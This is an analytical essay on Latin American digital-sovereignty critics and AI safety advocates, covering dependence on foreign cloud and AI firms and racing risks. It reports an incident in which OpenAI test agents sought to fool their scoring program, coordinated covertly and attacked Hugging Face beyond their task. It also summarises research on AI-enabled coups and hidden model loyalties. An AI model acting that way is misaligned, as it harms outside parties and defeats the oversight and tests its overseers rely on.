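# Latin American sovereignty critics, AI safety advocates and the concentration of power in foreign AI firms

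## The two debates and the market they both describe

A few companies, most of them American and most of the rest Chinese, build the world's most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People use these systems to write, translate and program, and increasingly to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Almost all other countries, including every country in Latin America, get them from abroad. Two groups of critics object to this arrangement and name the same companies, but they have different worries.

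Sovereignty critics are the scholars, activists, officials and commentators who object to Latin America's dependence on foreign AI firms. Dependence here means relying on a supplier that one can neither replace quickly nor influence. AI safety advocates are the researchers and campaigners whose main concern is large-scale or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Both groups complain of a concentration of power, though they usually have different kinds of power in mind. Concentration of power here means that a few companies or governments control AI and the decisions that depend on it.

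### Who belongs to each group

Sovereignty critics agree more on the problem than on what to do about it. The moderates include officials of the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), a United Nations body based in Santiago, Chile. On 2 December 2026, an ECLAC ministerial conference in São Paulo adopted eLAC2028, a regional agenda for digital policy and AI. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reports that twenty-four countries approved it, hoping to produce value of their own rather than only consume technology. Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, told the news agency EFE that he understands digital sovereignty as a greater capacity to decide, so that countries buy technology with good information and from several suppliers, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca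 estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). He does not think Latin America has to take part in every link of the AI chain.

Other critics would find that too little. Nearly everyone in this debate endorses the phrase "AI sovereignty", which means a country's ability to decide how people build, obtain and use AI on its territory, but writers disagree about how much a country must own to have any sovereignty. The complaint also has an economic version. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, ECLAC's executive secretary, said in October 2026 that the region's real challenge was to get better at creating, capturing and distributing the value that AI generates, rather than to take part in the AI revolution (Belaich, 2026, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*). Power here means the ability to set terms, such as what a service costs, whose law covers it and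 where the income ends up, and foreign firms already have a good deal of it.

AI safety advocates tend to mean something more drastic, the power that would come from advanced AI itself. A company or government might use that power to overwhelm everyone else, or the systems might become impossible for anyone to correct or stop, which is known as loss of control. These advocates include university researchers, employees of AI companies, and campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. They are, if anything, more divided than the sovereignty critics. Some help build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they would rather have careful developers in the lead, while others think nobody should be building the next one yet.

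Some people belong to both sides, since a researcher in Bogotá can fear a catastrophe and also object to who owns the servers. Some arguments are also hard to assign to either side. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher at a Mexican university, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term, common in safety writing, for AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Aguilera Briones then asks who has the authority to say that AGI has arrived, which is a question of sovereignty. The answer can move company valuations, trigger or delay regulation, and change whether a state decides to build AI, buy it or depend on others for it.

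Aguilera Briones assessed the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, to show how much the answer depends on the definition. Current systems counted as AGI only under the family based on performance alone. They did not count under three others, and the result under the economic family was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring and acknowledges that the exercise is a demonstration, not a test. It still illustrates that a country that adopts someone else's definition also adopts the conclusions that follow from it. The paper proposes "definitional sovereignty", an institutional capacity to contest, certify and revise such categories in public.

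### The layers of the industry

The AI industry has several layers, and the degree of control differs between them, but both groups speak of "the AI companies" as if they were a single block.

Chips are the bottom layer. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This layer is therefore not purely American, but the United States has done more than any other government to decide who may buy the chips. It does this mainly through export controls, which require suppliers to get permission before providing a technology to foreigners.

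Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business in most of the world; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are among the leaders in China. Chips and data centres together are usually called compute.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the system performs well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. American companies such as Meta pioneered this practice, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of what AI sovereignty can mean for countries without a frontier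 developer.

Most people encounter AI through applications, such as a tutoring program or a tool that sorts legal files. Many firms, including local ones, compete at this layer. This is where Llinás thinks Latin America could become a power, and he gives agriculture as an example.

Some companies own businesses in several of these layers, and a company's rival in one layer is often its customer in another. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. The newer model companies have challenged Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but they need those companies' money, infrastructure and users to grow, as Ariadna Trillas argues in *Mapa de poder de la IA* (2026), a dossier in the Spanish magazine Alternativas económicas.

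There is a counter-argument, at least for models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo that said the leading developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental prevented one of them from overtaking another. The lead has proved contestable, but they also estimate that the cost of developing leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which limits the competition to those who can pay.

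### Latin America's place in the numbers

Much of the statistical evidence about the region comes from one publication, the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which ECLAC produces with Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. The 2025 edition came out on 3 October. According to ECLAC's *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the region produces 6.6% of world output but receives 1.12% of world investment in AI. It accounts for 14% of visits to AI services, somewhat more than its 11% share of the world's internet users.

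By simple division, the region gets about a sixth of the AI investment its economic weight would suggest. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the 1.12% refers to the 19 countries in the index. Its foreword cites a different ECLAC study, which found that the region invests a quarter of what one would expect. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but large by both estimates.

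The 14% figure is easier to misread because it counts visits, which do not measure spending, let alone dependence. ECLAC adds that the region mostly consumes ready-made products with low technical requirements. The contrast between heavy use and light investment is striking, and both figures have circulated in the press. In September 2026, EFE opened its report on a digital sovereignty debate at the UN General Assembly with them, as printed in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026).

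The index's directors draw a different conclusion from it than many sovereignty critics do. They want faster adoption and more investment, and they complain that the region often prioritizes regulatory debates that could hold the technology back. Their acknowledgements thank staff of Google and Amazon Web Services for support. None of this makes the 1.12% figure wrong, but the figure fits an argument for attracting more foreign capital at least as well as one for keeping foreign firms at a distance.

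The 2026 edition, published on 20 October and covering 20 countries, has more on compute. Brazil holds 87.7% of the region's GPUs and 92% of its processing capacity, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). A shared Latin American computing network would therefore be largely Brazilian at the start. Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore, which the index uses for comparison, average about 29 times as many GPUs per million inhabitants as the region. None of those five is a leading AI power, so the region trails countries that are themselves customers of foreign AI firms. At the launch, the presenters urged governments to pool their efforts, arguing that no country in the region could reach technological self-sufficiency alone. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reported that about 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget.

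### The global figures

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They appear to take the number from the Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They call these two countries the "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The labels are useful shorthand, but they put Germany in the same category as Bolivia.

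In *Gobernar la IA que no fabricamos*, a column in the Colombian newspaper *La República*, Jiménez Londoño (2026) cites figures from the market analysts Synergy Research showing that 20 markets, none of them in Latin America, hold 60% of the world's large-scale cloud capacity. The region has some of the remaining 40%, and Soto and colleagues describe the data centre industries of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico as robust. They also report nearly 200 million dollars of public investment in data centres across the region in 2025, against private announcements of more than 8 billion over the following ten years. If even half of that private money arrives, most new capacity on Latin American soil will belong to private companies, and the location of the servers will be a poor guide to who controls them. Llinás said in São Paulo that countries should not serve merely as territory for data centres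 and needed some room to manage the data inside.

The gap between open-weight and closed models matters because a country can keep an open-weight model whatever its developer or a foreign government later decides. Woodward and Rogoyski's best evidence on this gap comes from a test of hacking ability. Moonshot presented its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison with the leading closed models. One part of the test had 41 tasks involving recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

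In another part, the models had to work through a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance from them. Hacking is also a narrow basis for comparison, and a ministry that wants to summarise court files or translate school materials would need a different test. It would also need chips to run the model on.

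### Three things that people call concentration

In its most familiar sense, concentration means market share, where a few sellers account for most of the sales. A second sense is control of a chokepoint, a point in the supply chain that others must pass through and cannot quickly get around, as ASML has with its machines. A third is political power over others, the ability to make decisions for people who have no say in them, or to punish them for deciding differently. A government can hold this power over a company's foreign customers without selling anything itself, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to foreigners.

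Market share, control of a chokepoint and power over a government often go together, but they need not. Suppose that four fifths of the businesses in Uruguay subscribe to the same foreign chat assistant, and the seller raises the price by half. The businesses lose money because of the seller's market share. But if they can switch to a comparable product within two weeks, the seller does not control a chokepoint. It also has no way to tell the Uruguayan government what to do.

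Latin America's 1.12% share of AI investment shows where capital goes, but it measures none of the three, since a country could attract a great deal of capital and still depend on one supplier. The 90% figure for frontier compute comes closer, because it describes a resource that two governments could ration, but it does not show how hard it would be for a given country to manage with less.

The distinction also affects what each group would count as a solution, even though both may denounce the same five or six firms. A sovereignty critic who worries about market share may be content with more suppliers, as Llinás seems to be. A safety advocate who fears that several developers are cutting precautions to stay ahead of one another may think more suppliers would make matters worse, and might even welcome a chokepoint where a regulator could intervene.

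## The sovereignty case: dependence on foreign AI firms as a loss of self-government

The sovereignty critics' strongest argument is that a government that wants to change course some years after buying foreign technology will need the supplier's cooperation. The foreign company, or the government whose laws bind that company, then has a say in decisions that voters believed they had left to their own officials. Few of these critics object to foreign technology as such.

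In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, Guilherme Schneider, a consultant on digital government, gives an invented but plausible example in which nobody has to break a law. A Latin American government under pressure over crime accepts generous credit from a Chinese or Western consortium and installs cameras, facial recognition and software that predicts where crimes will happen. At first the government gets crime maps and dashboards. Over time the police deploy their officers according to algorithms that the vendor controls. When civil society groups ask about false matches or political surveillance, the vendor tells officials that the code is a trade secret. If the government insists, it risks losing its financing, technical support and future updates.

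### From renting to dependence

Dependence usually starts when a ministry rents cloud capacity, a sensible decision because renting is quicker than building a data centre and the supplier does most of the maintenance. The ministry's programmers then write their tax or benefits software around that supplier's databases and security tools. They get good at using these tools but have little occasion to learn how to replace them, while the supplier's engineers gain experience running a national system.

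Attempts to prevent dependence on foreign AI firms can add to it. Brazil's federal government runs a programme that teaches technology managers to avoid dependence on large suppliers. But one of its courses, on AI ethics, uses content from Microsoft, as Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo ensina servidor a evitar “dependência tecnológica”, mas usa Microsoft*.

Critics often add that data also accumulate abroad. In Brazil, that claim is weaker for federal files than for the chats and documents that citizens and businesses give to foreign assistants on ordinary commercial terms. Brazilian rules forbid cloud suppliers from using federal agencies' information to improve their AI, according to *Desafios Estruturais da Nuvem de Governo para a Autonomia Tecnológica*, a University of Brasília study (Viana and Albuquerque, 2026). The rules also require agencies to keep most legally restricted information,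 such as tax and banking records, in a cloud that public bodies run.

Moving to another supplier then becomes expensive, because the agency would have to rewrite software, retrain staff and run two systems side by side for a while. Viana and Albuquerque add that the old supplier sets the licence terms and the timetable of updates. The industry calls this vendor lock-in. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending, examined one public body's cloud services in 2026 and warned that the body relied on a single supplier and lacked robust means of switching.

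A supplier in this position can raise its prices or stop supporting a product, and the agency has to adapt. Companies also seek influence more directly. Journalists at the Brazilian outlet Núcleo identified 75 government-relations staff working for 15 large technology companies, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). Two thirds had previously worked in public bodies such as ministries, legislatures and regulators. The companies hired about half of them between 2021 and 2023, when Congress was considering a bill to regulate online platforms. This hiring is good evidence of influence but not of lock-in, because a company can lobby a government that buys nothing from it.

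### The Brazilian federal contracts

Brazil is the best-documented case. Two state-owned companies, Serpro and Dataprev, process much of the federal government's data. Nassif (2026) writes in *Brasil a caminho de possuir a própria nuvem soberana* that when Esther Dweck became minister of management, she found fragile digital infrastructure and public data scattered across commercial clouds. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Huawei supply the government today.

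In the first, Serpro acts as a broker, reselling commercial cloud services to agencies that sign contracts with it. One such purchase, described in a procurement file that the Presidency published on gov.br (2026), totals R$8.18 million: about 4.06 million brokerage units a year at R$1.77 each, plus 768 hours of professional services at R$1,297 an hour. The price table gives no breakdown by supplier. Since the law lets agencies hire state companies directly, they can often skip competitive tendering, as the tax authority did for a cloud contract with Serpro (Receita Federal, 2026). A foreign company can therefore serve an agency without having competed for that agency's business.

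The second channel is the Government Cloud, where Serpro and Dataprev run the suppliers' technology in their own data centres. Serpro has installed systems from AWS, Huawei, Google and Oracle. Having four suppliers protects against lock-in only if a given system can move from one supplier's platform to another's.

*Contratos, Códigos e Controle* (Silva, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Brazilian public sector spent at least R$23 billion on foreign technology, including but not limited to cloud and AI, between 2014 and 2025. One federal purchasing database shows R$3.27 billion for Microsoft over the same years.

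Much of what the public knows about the contracts comes from one critical journalist, Luiz Queiroz of the news site Capital Digital. In the site's *Soberania digital*, he writes that the contracts do not always make clear who controls the technology, which companies can access strategic information, how much each supplier earns or what guarantees the state obtained. Confidentiality clauses, trade secrets and security restrictions limit what outsiders can read. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since nobody should publish the security layout of a tax database, but it is harder to justify hiding how much Google receives.

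According to Queiroz, the TCU's ruling 1.380/2026 found weaknesses in the Government Cloud concerning sovereignty, technological dependence and the continuity of public services. AWS Outposts, the Amazon system used by the state companies Serpro and Dataprev, relies on outside components for some management functions. The auditors also said that foreign authorities could issue orders affecting information the suppliers hold, and they told both companies to plan for at least two separate data centres per supplier. Serpro says that Brazilian law governs its environments and that its partners have no direct access to protected data.

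The worry about foreign orders comes mainly from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. It lets US authorities, through due legal process, demand data that a company under their jurisdiction holds or controls, even if the servers are in Brasília. Such an order achieves little if the company has only encrypted files and Serpro alone has the keys, so who holds the keys matters more than where the servers are.

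Capital Digital connects this to the sanctions the United States imposed in July 2025 on Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court. Brazilian banks with international business faced a possible conflict between American demands and Brazilian law until the United States lifted the sanctions in December. The episode shows that an American government was willing to use economic leverage against a Brazilian judge, which makes the critics' scenario less far-fetched than it would have seemed a few years earlier. It does not show that the United States has ever taken Brazilian files through a cloud company.

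A more recent decision shows how dependence can spread to local companies. In November 2026 Dataprev began to set up a register of integrators, the firms that build and maintain systems for it. To join, a firm needs accreditation from one of six foreign manufacturers: Oracle, AWS, Google Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Salesforce or ServiceNow. Capital Digital's *Lula critica poder das big techs, enquanto Dataprev restringe contratos* explains that the integrators will compete with one another but the manufacturers will not, and that a manufacturer may help design a system before Dataprev advertises the work. Dataprev can still hire other firms by other procedures, but a Brazilian software company that wants this work has a reason to train its staff in a foreign supplier's products rather than develop its own. Days later, President Lula warned in a speech prepared for a summit in Manila that excessive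 concentration of technological power threatened societies.

### What a sovereign cloud would change

The government accepts part of the criticism. According to Queiroz's *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira* (2026), Serpro concedes that although the Government Cloud keeps data in the country and in the hands of Brazilian operators, it gives Brazil no control over how the platforms evolve. In September 2026 the management ministry, Serpro, the industrial development agency and the national development bank therefore consulted companies about a successor, the Brazilian Cloud. MGI/SERPRO/ABDI/BNDES's *Caderno de Apoio da Escuta de Mercado sobre Solução de Nuvem Brasileira* (2026) lists their preliminary requirements.

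| | Commercial cloud through a broker | Government Cloud | Brazilian Cloud (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Depends on the contract | Brazil | Brazil |
| Operator | The supplier | Serpro or Dataprev | A state company |
| Who can develop the core software | The supplier | Mostly the supplier | Institutions and staff in Brazil |
| Hardware | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign, from several makers |

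The state operator alone would control the encryption keys for the most critical data and would keep them on special hardware inside the country. Suppliers would have no permanent remote access, and the operator would have to authorise and record any exceptional visit. The software would follow open standards so that agencies could move their systems without rewriting them.

One requirement is a disconnection test, in which engineers would install the platform in a laboratory, cut its international connection and check whether people could still log in, run programs, reach databases, restore backups and administer the system. The test would give products a concrete standard for sovereignty, which is otherwise a vague political term. Serpro has already expanded its own technical checks from about 70 to about 500, after finding that products that complied on paper did not always do so in practice.

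The project would not end dependence on foreign firms. It covers software but not hardware purchases, so Nvidia's chips would remain a bottleneck. Felipe Guth, an adviser at the ministry, said that the government would keep buying foreign commercial services where they suited it. At the consultation, held on Microsoft Teams, a representative of Magalu Cloud, a Brazilian provider, asked why there was no minimum level of technological sovereignty. The organisers answered that they were still working it out, because a high bar might exclude every supplier and a low one would achieve little.

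It is unclear how far the Brazilian pattern holds elsewhere. Aguayo's *Curated Synthesis for ILIA AI Sovereignty Operationalization* uses data from the 2025 Latin American index to build a preliminary score for AI sovereignty. Chile scored highest at 63.8, followed by Brazil at 63.3 and Uruguay at 62.0, while Mexico scored 35.4. But the index doesn't directly measure who operates a country's clouds, which foreign laws apply to them or how hard it would be to leave them, so the ranking helps compare countries' capacity but provides little evidence about the form of dependence that most worries the critics.

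### Who makes the argument

Critics who agree on all this can still want very different things. Political economists focus mainly on who profits from technology and who gains knowledge from it. The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap describes the largest technology companies as intellectual monopolies, which gather knowledge that universities, start-ups and customers helped to produce and then charge others for using it. On this view, a ministry that rents cloud services would spend money and also lose the chance to build its own expertise. A related article, *Soberania tecnológica e disputa por hegemonia*, traces Brazil's deepening dependence to neoliberal policies and argues that a demand for technological sovereignty needs a wider political project behind it. Kenzo Soares, a researcher in the same tradition, discusses the state oil company Petrobras in the Institute of Network Cultures'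 *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026). Petrobras runs some of the most powerful supercomputers in the Global South, yet its strategic oil data sit on North American servers, which suggests that more computing power alone would not end the dependence.

Theorists of data colonialism have a different complaint from the political economists. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the scholars most closely associated with the term, compare the collection of data about people's lives to the colonial seizure of land and resources. In *Território, tecnosfera e psicosfera* (2026), geographers use the idea to describe a world digital economy in which the countries of the South have a subordinate role. Renata Ávila Pinto, in *Soberania digital ou colonialismo digital?*, argues that communities, countries and regions must recover ownership of the main information infrastructure before they can stop mass violations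 of privacy. Generous royalties from a foreign company for Brazilian data would meet a good part of the political economists' complaint, but would hardly satisfy someone who thinks the company should not have taken the data in the first place.

Social movements treat digital sovereignty as a political struggle with identifiable opponents. *Multimillonarios de la tecnología contra la soberanía digital del Sur* (Moreno and Zarref, 2026) opens with the technology billionaires in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration. *Tech for the Global Majority* (Kilic and Avila, 2025) interprets the same scene as a commercial calculation rather than a change of beliefs, and calls for coordinated action by the South. An issue of the magazine Internet Ciudadana (2026) shows the range of the movements' concerns, with one article by Moreno on whether AI can serve the people and another on technology giants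 and the dependence of peasant farmers. Activists do not always look to the state for a remedy. Truthout's *Mexican Activists Are Building Digital Defenses Against Big Tech Colonialism* describes some who promote autonomous and feminist servers to protect communities at risk.

In her column *Soberania digital*, the computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) complains that the sovereignty debate usually stops at bringing data centres and data home. Submarine cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents, and the path a message takes depends on agreements between networks and on a routing protocol that users never see. A country could hold every server on its soil and still have little influence over these layers of the internet.

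A conservative version of the argument concerns national power. Degaut and Cademartori (2026), in *Fronteira invisível do poder*, an article in the newspaper Gazeta do Povo, propose the term "cognitive sovereignty" for a nation's ability to keep reliable access to the technologies that produce and process intelligence. They do not ask Brazil to make all its own chips or develop the most sophisticated models alone. Their main example is the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. In their account, the company responded to the restriction on foreigners by suspending access for everyone, which they liken to an embargo. A binding guarantee of supply from Washington would give Degaut and Cademartori much of what they want, but it would give the movements almost nothing.

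### Mercado Libre and the price of autonomy

One objection is that Latin American companies can exploit Latin Americans too. Mercado Libre, which began in Argentina, runs the region's largest online marketplace and a big payments business. It could impose harsh terms on the sellers who depend on it, or use their payment records against them, just as a foreign company could. In Schneider's policing example, a local vendor could also claim trade secrecy.

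Phenomenal World's *Technolatinas* (2025) offers critics a partial answer by arguing that the region's new technology companies still depend largely on infrastructure owned by firms such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Mercado Libre is also not straightforwardly Latin American, since its parent company is incorporated in the United States and trades on Nasdaq. But a seller who pays an unfair fee is no better off because the marketplace itself depends on another firm's infrastructure.

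The better answer to the objection is to stop treating local ownership as the goal. Aguayo suggests asking who benefits from a sovereignty project and who loses, and stresses that control over infrastructure does not make its use legitimate. On that view, a domestic monopoly needs public oversight as much as a foreign one does. The foreign supplier still differs because another country's government can give it orders. The objection therefore defeats the nationalist form of the argument but does not answer the worry about outside interference.

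The other objection is that foreign clouds have economies of scale that no Latin American state can match, and that the Brazilian state's own record gives little reason for confidence in its competence. The TCU counted 225 data centres in federal universities and institutes, and found little use of the cloud and repeated purchases of the same technology (Coutinho, 2026, *TCU aponta fragmentação de data centers e compras de TI nas federais*). In October 2026 it reported that none of 239 federal organisations had fully implemented a basic set of 56 security measures (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético*). That finding suggests that a badly run national cloud could expose citizens to more harm than a well-run foreign one, though it does not prove that renting is safer, because a customer of Amazon still has to manage its own passwords and permissions.

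The critics can reply that autonomy works like insurance. If a foreign service saves a ministry R$50 million a year and a sudden cut-off would cost R$1 billion, the saving is worth the risk if the chance of a cut-off is below 5% a year. The potential loss is far smaller for a public library's catalogue, which makes the foreign service an easy choice, but it may be enormous for pension payments. A comparison made at signing can also overstate the saving, because the supplier can raise prices once the ministry is unable to leave.

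This reply does not justify replacing everything, and few critics now ask for that. Viana and Albuquerque consider it unfeasible to eliminate technological dependence completely and recommend managing it as a risk. The dispute is over which systems are worth the extra expense. Outsiders can hardly settle it while contract prices and exit terms stay confidential, which strengthens the case for making the contracts public more than the case for any particular cloud.

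### Where catastrophe comes in

The writers discussed here mostly worry about problems other than extinction, though some sovereignty critics regard talk of it as a distraction from present harm. Viana and Albuquerque examine hardware, software, information, geopolitics and state capacity as limits on Brazil's autonomy, but they do not include the possibility of an AI system escaping its operators' control. The disconnection test covers only whether Brazil could keep a system running without its foreign supplier, so it would not show whether anyone could stop a system that was doing damage.

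Degaut and Cademartori write about large-scale danger, describing AI as a military multiplier and the contest between the great powers as a strategic race that carries a suspicion of war. But they stress the danger of exclusion, and point out that Brazil is not in the race. This would do little to reassure a safety advocate who wants the race to slow down.

Schneider comes closest to the safety advocates. In Modern Diplomacy, he warns that military AI can shorten the time to make decisions in a crisis and make miscalculation more likely. He also objects to the idea of a race because it encourages secrecy and pushes shared risks aside. The risks he names include accidents in autonomous systems and the growing control that a few companies and security services have over wealth and information.

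## The AI safety case: concentration and racing as sources of catastrophe

Many AI safety advocates start from a concern close to Schneider's complaint about the race. They argue that a company can want to be careful and still release a system it has not tested properly, because it expects its rivals to be less careful. Racing here means competition in which developers or states cut precautions for fear of falling behind. Advocates also describe two dangers that could arise even if every developer tested thoroughly. A small group could use advanced AI to seize power, or people could gradually lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Someone who accepts one of these arguments may well reject another.

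### Why a careful developer might cut corners

Two companies with models of about equal ability could each spend another three months looking for dangerous behaviour before release. If only one waits, the other wins customers and investment. Many advocates also expect AI systems to do much of the work of building their successors, in which case a three-month lead might grow instead of fading. Both companies might prefer that both wait, but neither can see what the other is doing, so each has a reason to release early.

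A company that skipped safety tests would keep the extra revenue, while most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on outsiders. Good intentions can add to the pressure to race, since a company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals may conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. A mistaken belief that a rival is close is enough to create this pressure. Economists have built formal models of such races, but the basic argument doesn't depend on them.

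There is some evidence that competition weakens AI firms' safety precautions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, when they had once had months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, and shorter tests are not necessarily weaker. In the same month the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its precautions against severe harm. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although the company promises to say so publicly and to keep the overall risk from rising much. The revision is better evidence than the testing times because OpenAI wrote that a competitor's behaviour could change its precautions.

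According to Woodward and Rogoyski, by 2026 developers had to raise money for enormous training costs and therefore publicised one release after another, often with marginal improvements. They call this part of their analysis speculative. It supports the claim that companies feel pressure to release, but frequent releases can still be well tested.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave advocates a concrete case of one company's testing harming another. To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own), which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that some agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible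 and, while looking for a way to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the program would check whether they had reached each answer in the intended way, and they wanted to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

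According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It published this account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they already had been. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident had also affected Modal Labs, a cloud provider. METR says the agents got into a computing environment rented by a Modal customer, not Modal's own systems.

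The damage was modest, but advocates worry that it fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no say in its precautions. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had used the same internal software to communicate in May, and that they compromised it and caused an outage in early July, before the intrusion. That looks like a missed warning. It is unclear whether competition explains why it was missed, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

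Woodward and Rogoyski object to the popular claim that the models went rogue. They argue that OpenAI told the models to find complex paths through a computer system and failed to enforce any boundaries, so the fault lies in human decisions about containment. METR's evidence only partly fits this view, since the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Better isolation would solve the problem if poor containment was the only cause. But if capable agents tend to work around obstacles, isolation has to improve as fast as the models do, which a company in a hurry may not manage.

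METR's investigation also shows how much the public's knowledge depends on the company being investigated. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, though the agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to examine the most serious.

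### How a small group could seize power

Every ruler depends on soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and falls if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need people who might refuse. A president could replace reluctant officers with systems trained to obey the president personally instead of the law.

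People might notice such a plan in time to stop it, so the paper also considers hidden loyalties. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving that person's interests. Because AI systems increasingly help build later ones, the loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next. Governments and armies could then end up using secretly loyal systems without any public official joining the conspiracy or knowing about it.

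Finally, a few insiders may have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could become very large. A handful of executives or officials might then command the equivalent of millions of skilled workers in strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else used weaker products. *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project of that size once needed the consent, or at least the silence, of many people.

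The attackers might not have to defeat an army. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the other forces not to intervene. Hacking is another route, if one company or country can disable or take over another's military systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each step. They want developers to write rules that forbid their models from assisting a coup, let auditors search for hidden loyalties, and protect the training process so that no employee can alter a model unnoticed. They say governments should require military systems to follow the law and should prevent any one person from controlling them all. To deal with exclusive access, they want developers to disclose what their best systems can do and share those capabilities with several independent bodies, so that a legislature or court, for example, does not face a far better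 equipped executive.

These safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and several would also help against ordinary corruption or sabotage. It is much harder to say how likely the danger is. Hadshar admits that the scenarios may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. She cites a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the date for automating all occupations was 2116, so the wording of a question can shift the forecast by about seventy years. An automated army would require far less than full automation, but the argument does depend on AI that people trust to act without them.

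Hadshar's article describes other ways power could become concentrated, without a coup. AI companies could become so rich that they supply most of a government's revenue, which would give the government less reason to care what voters want. The companies could also control the assistants and news summaries through which people learn about politics. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which elections continue and voters choose whoever promises them the most, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Such a group would be harder to resist than a military coup, because many people would be getting richer and democracy would have no clear end date.

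### Losing influence without a coup

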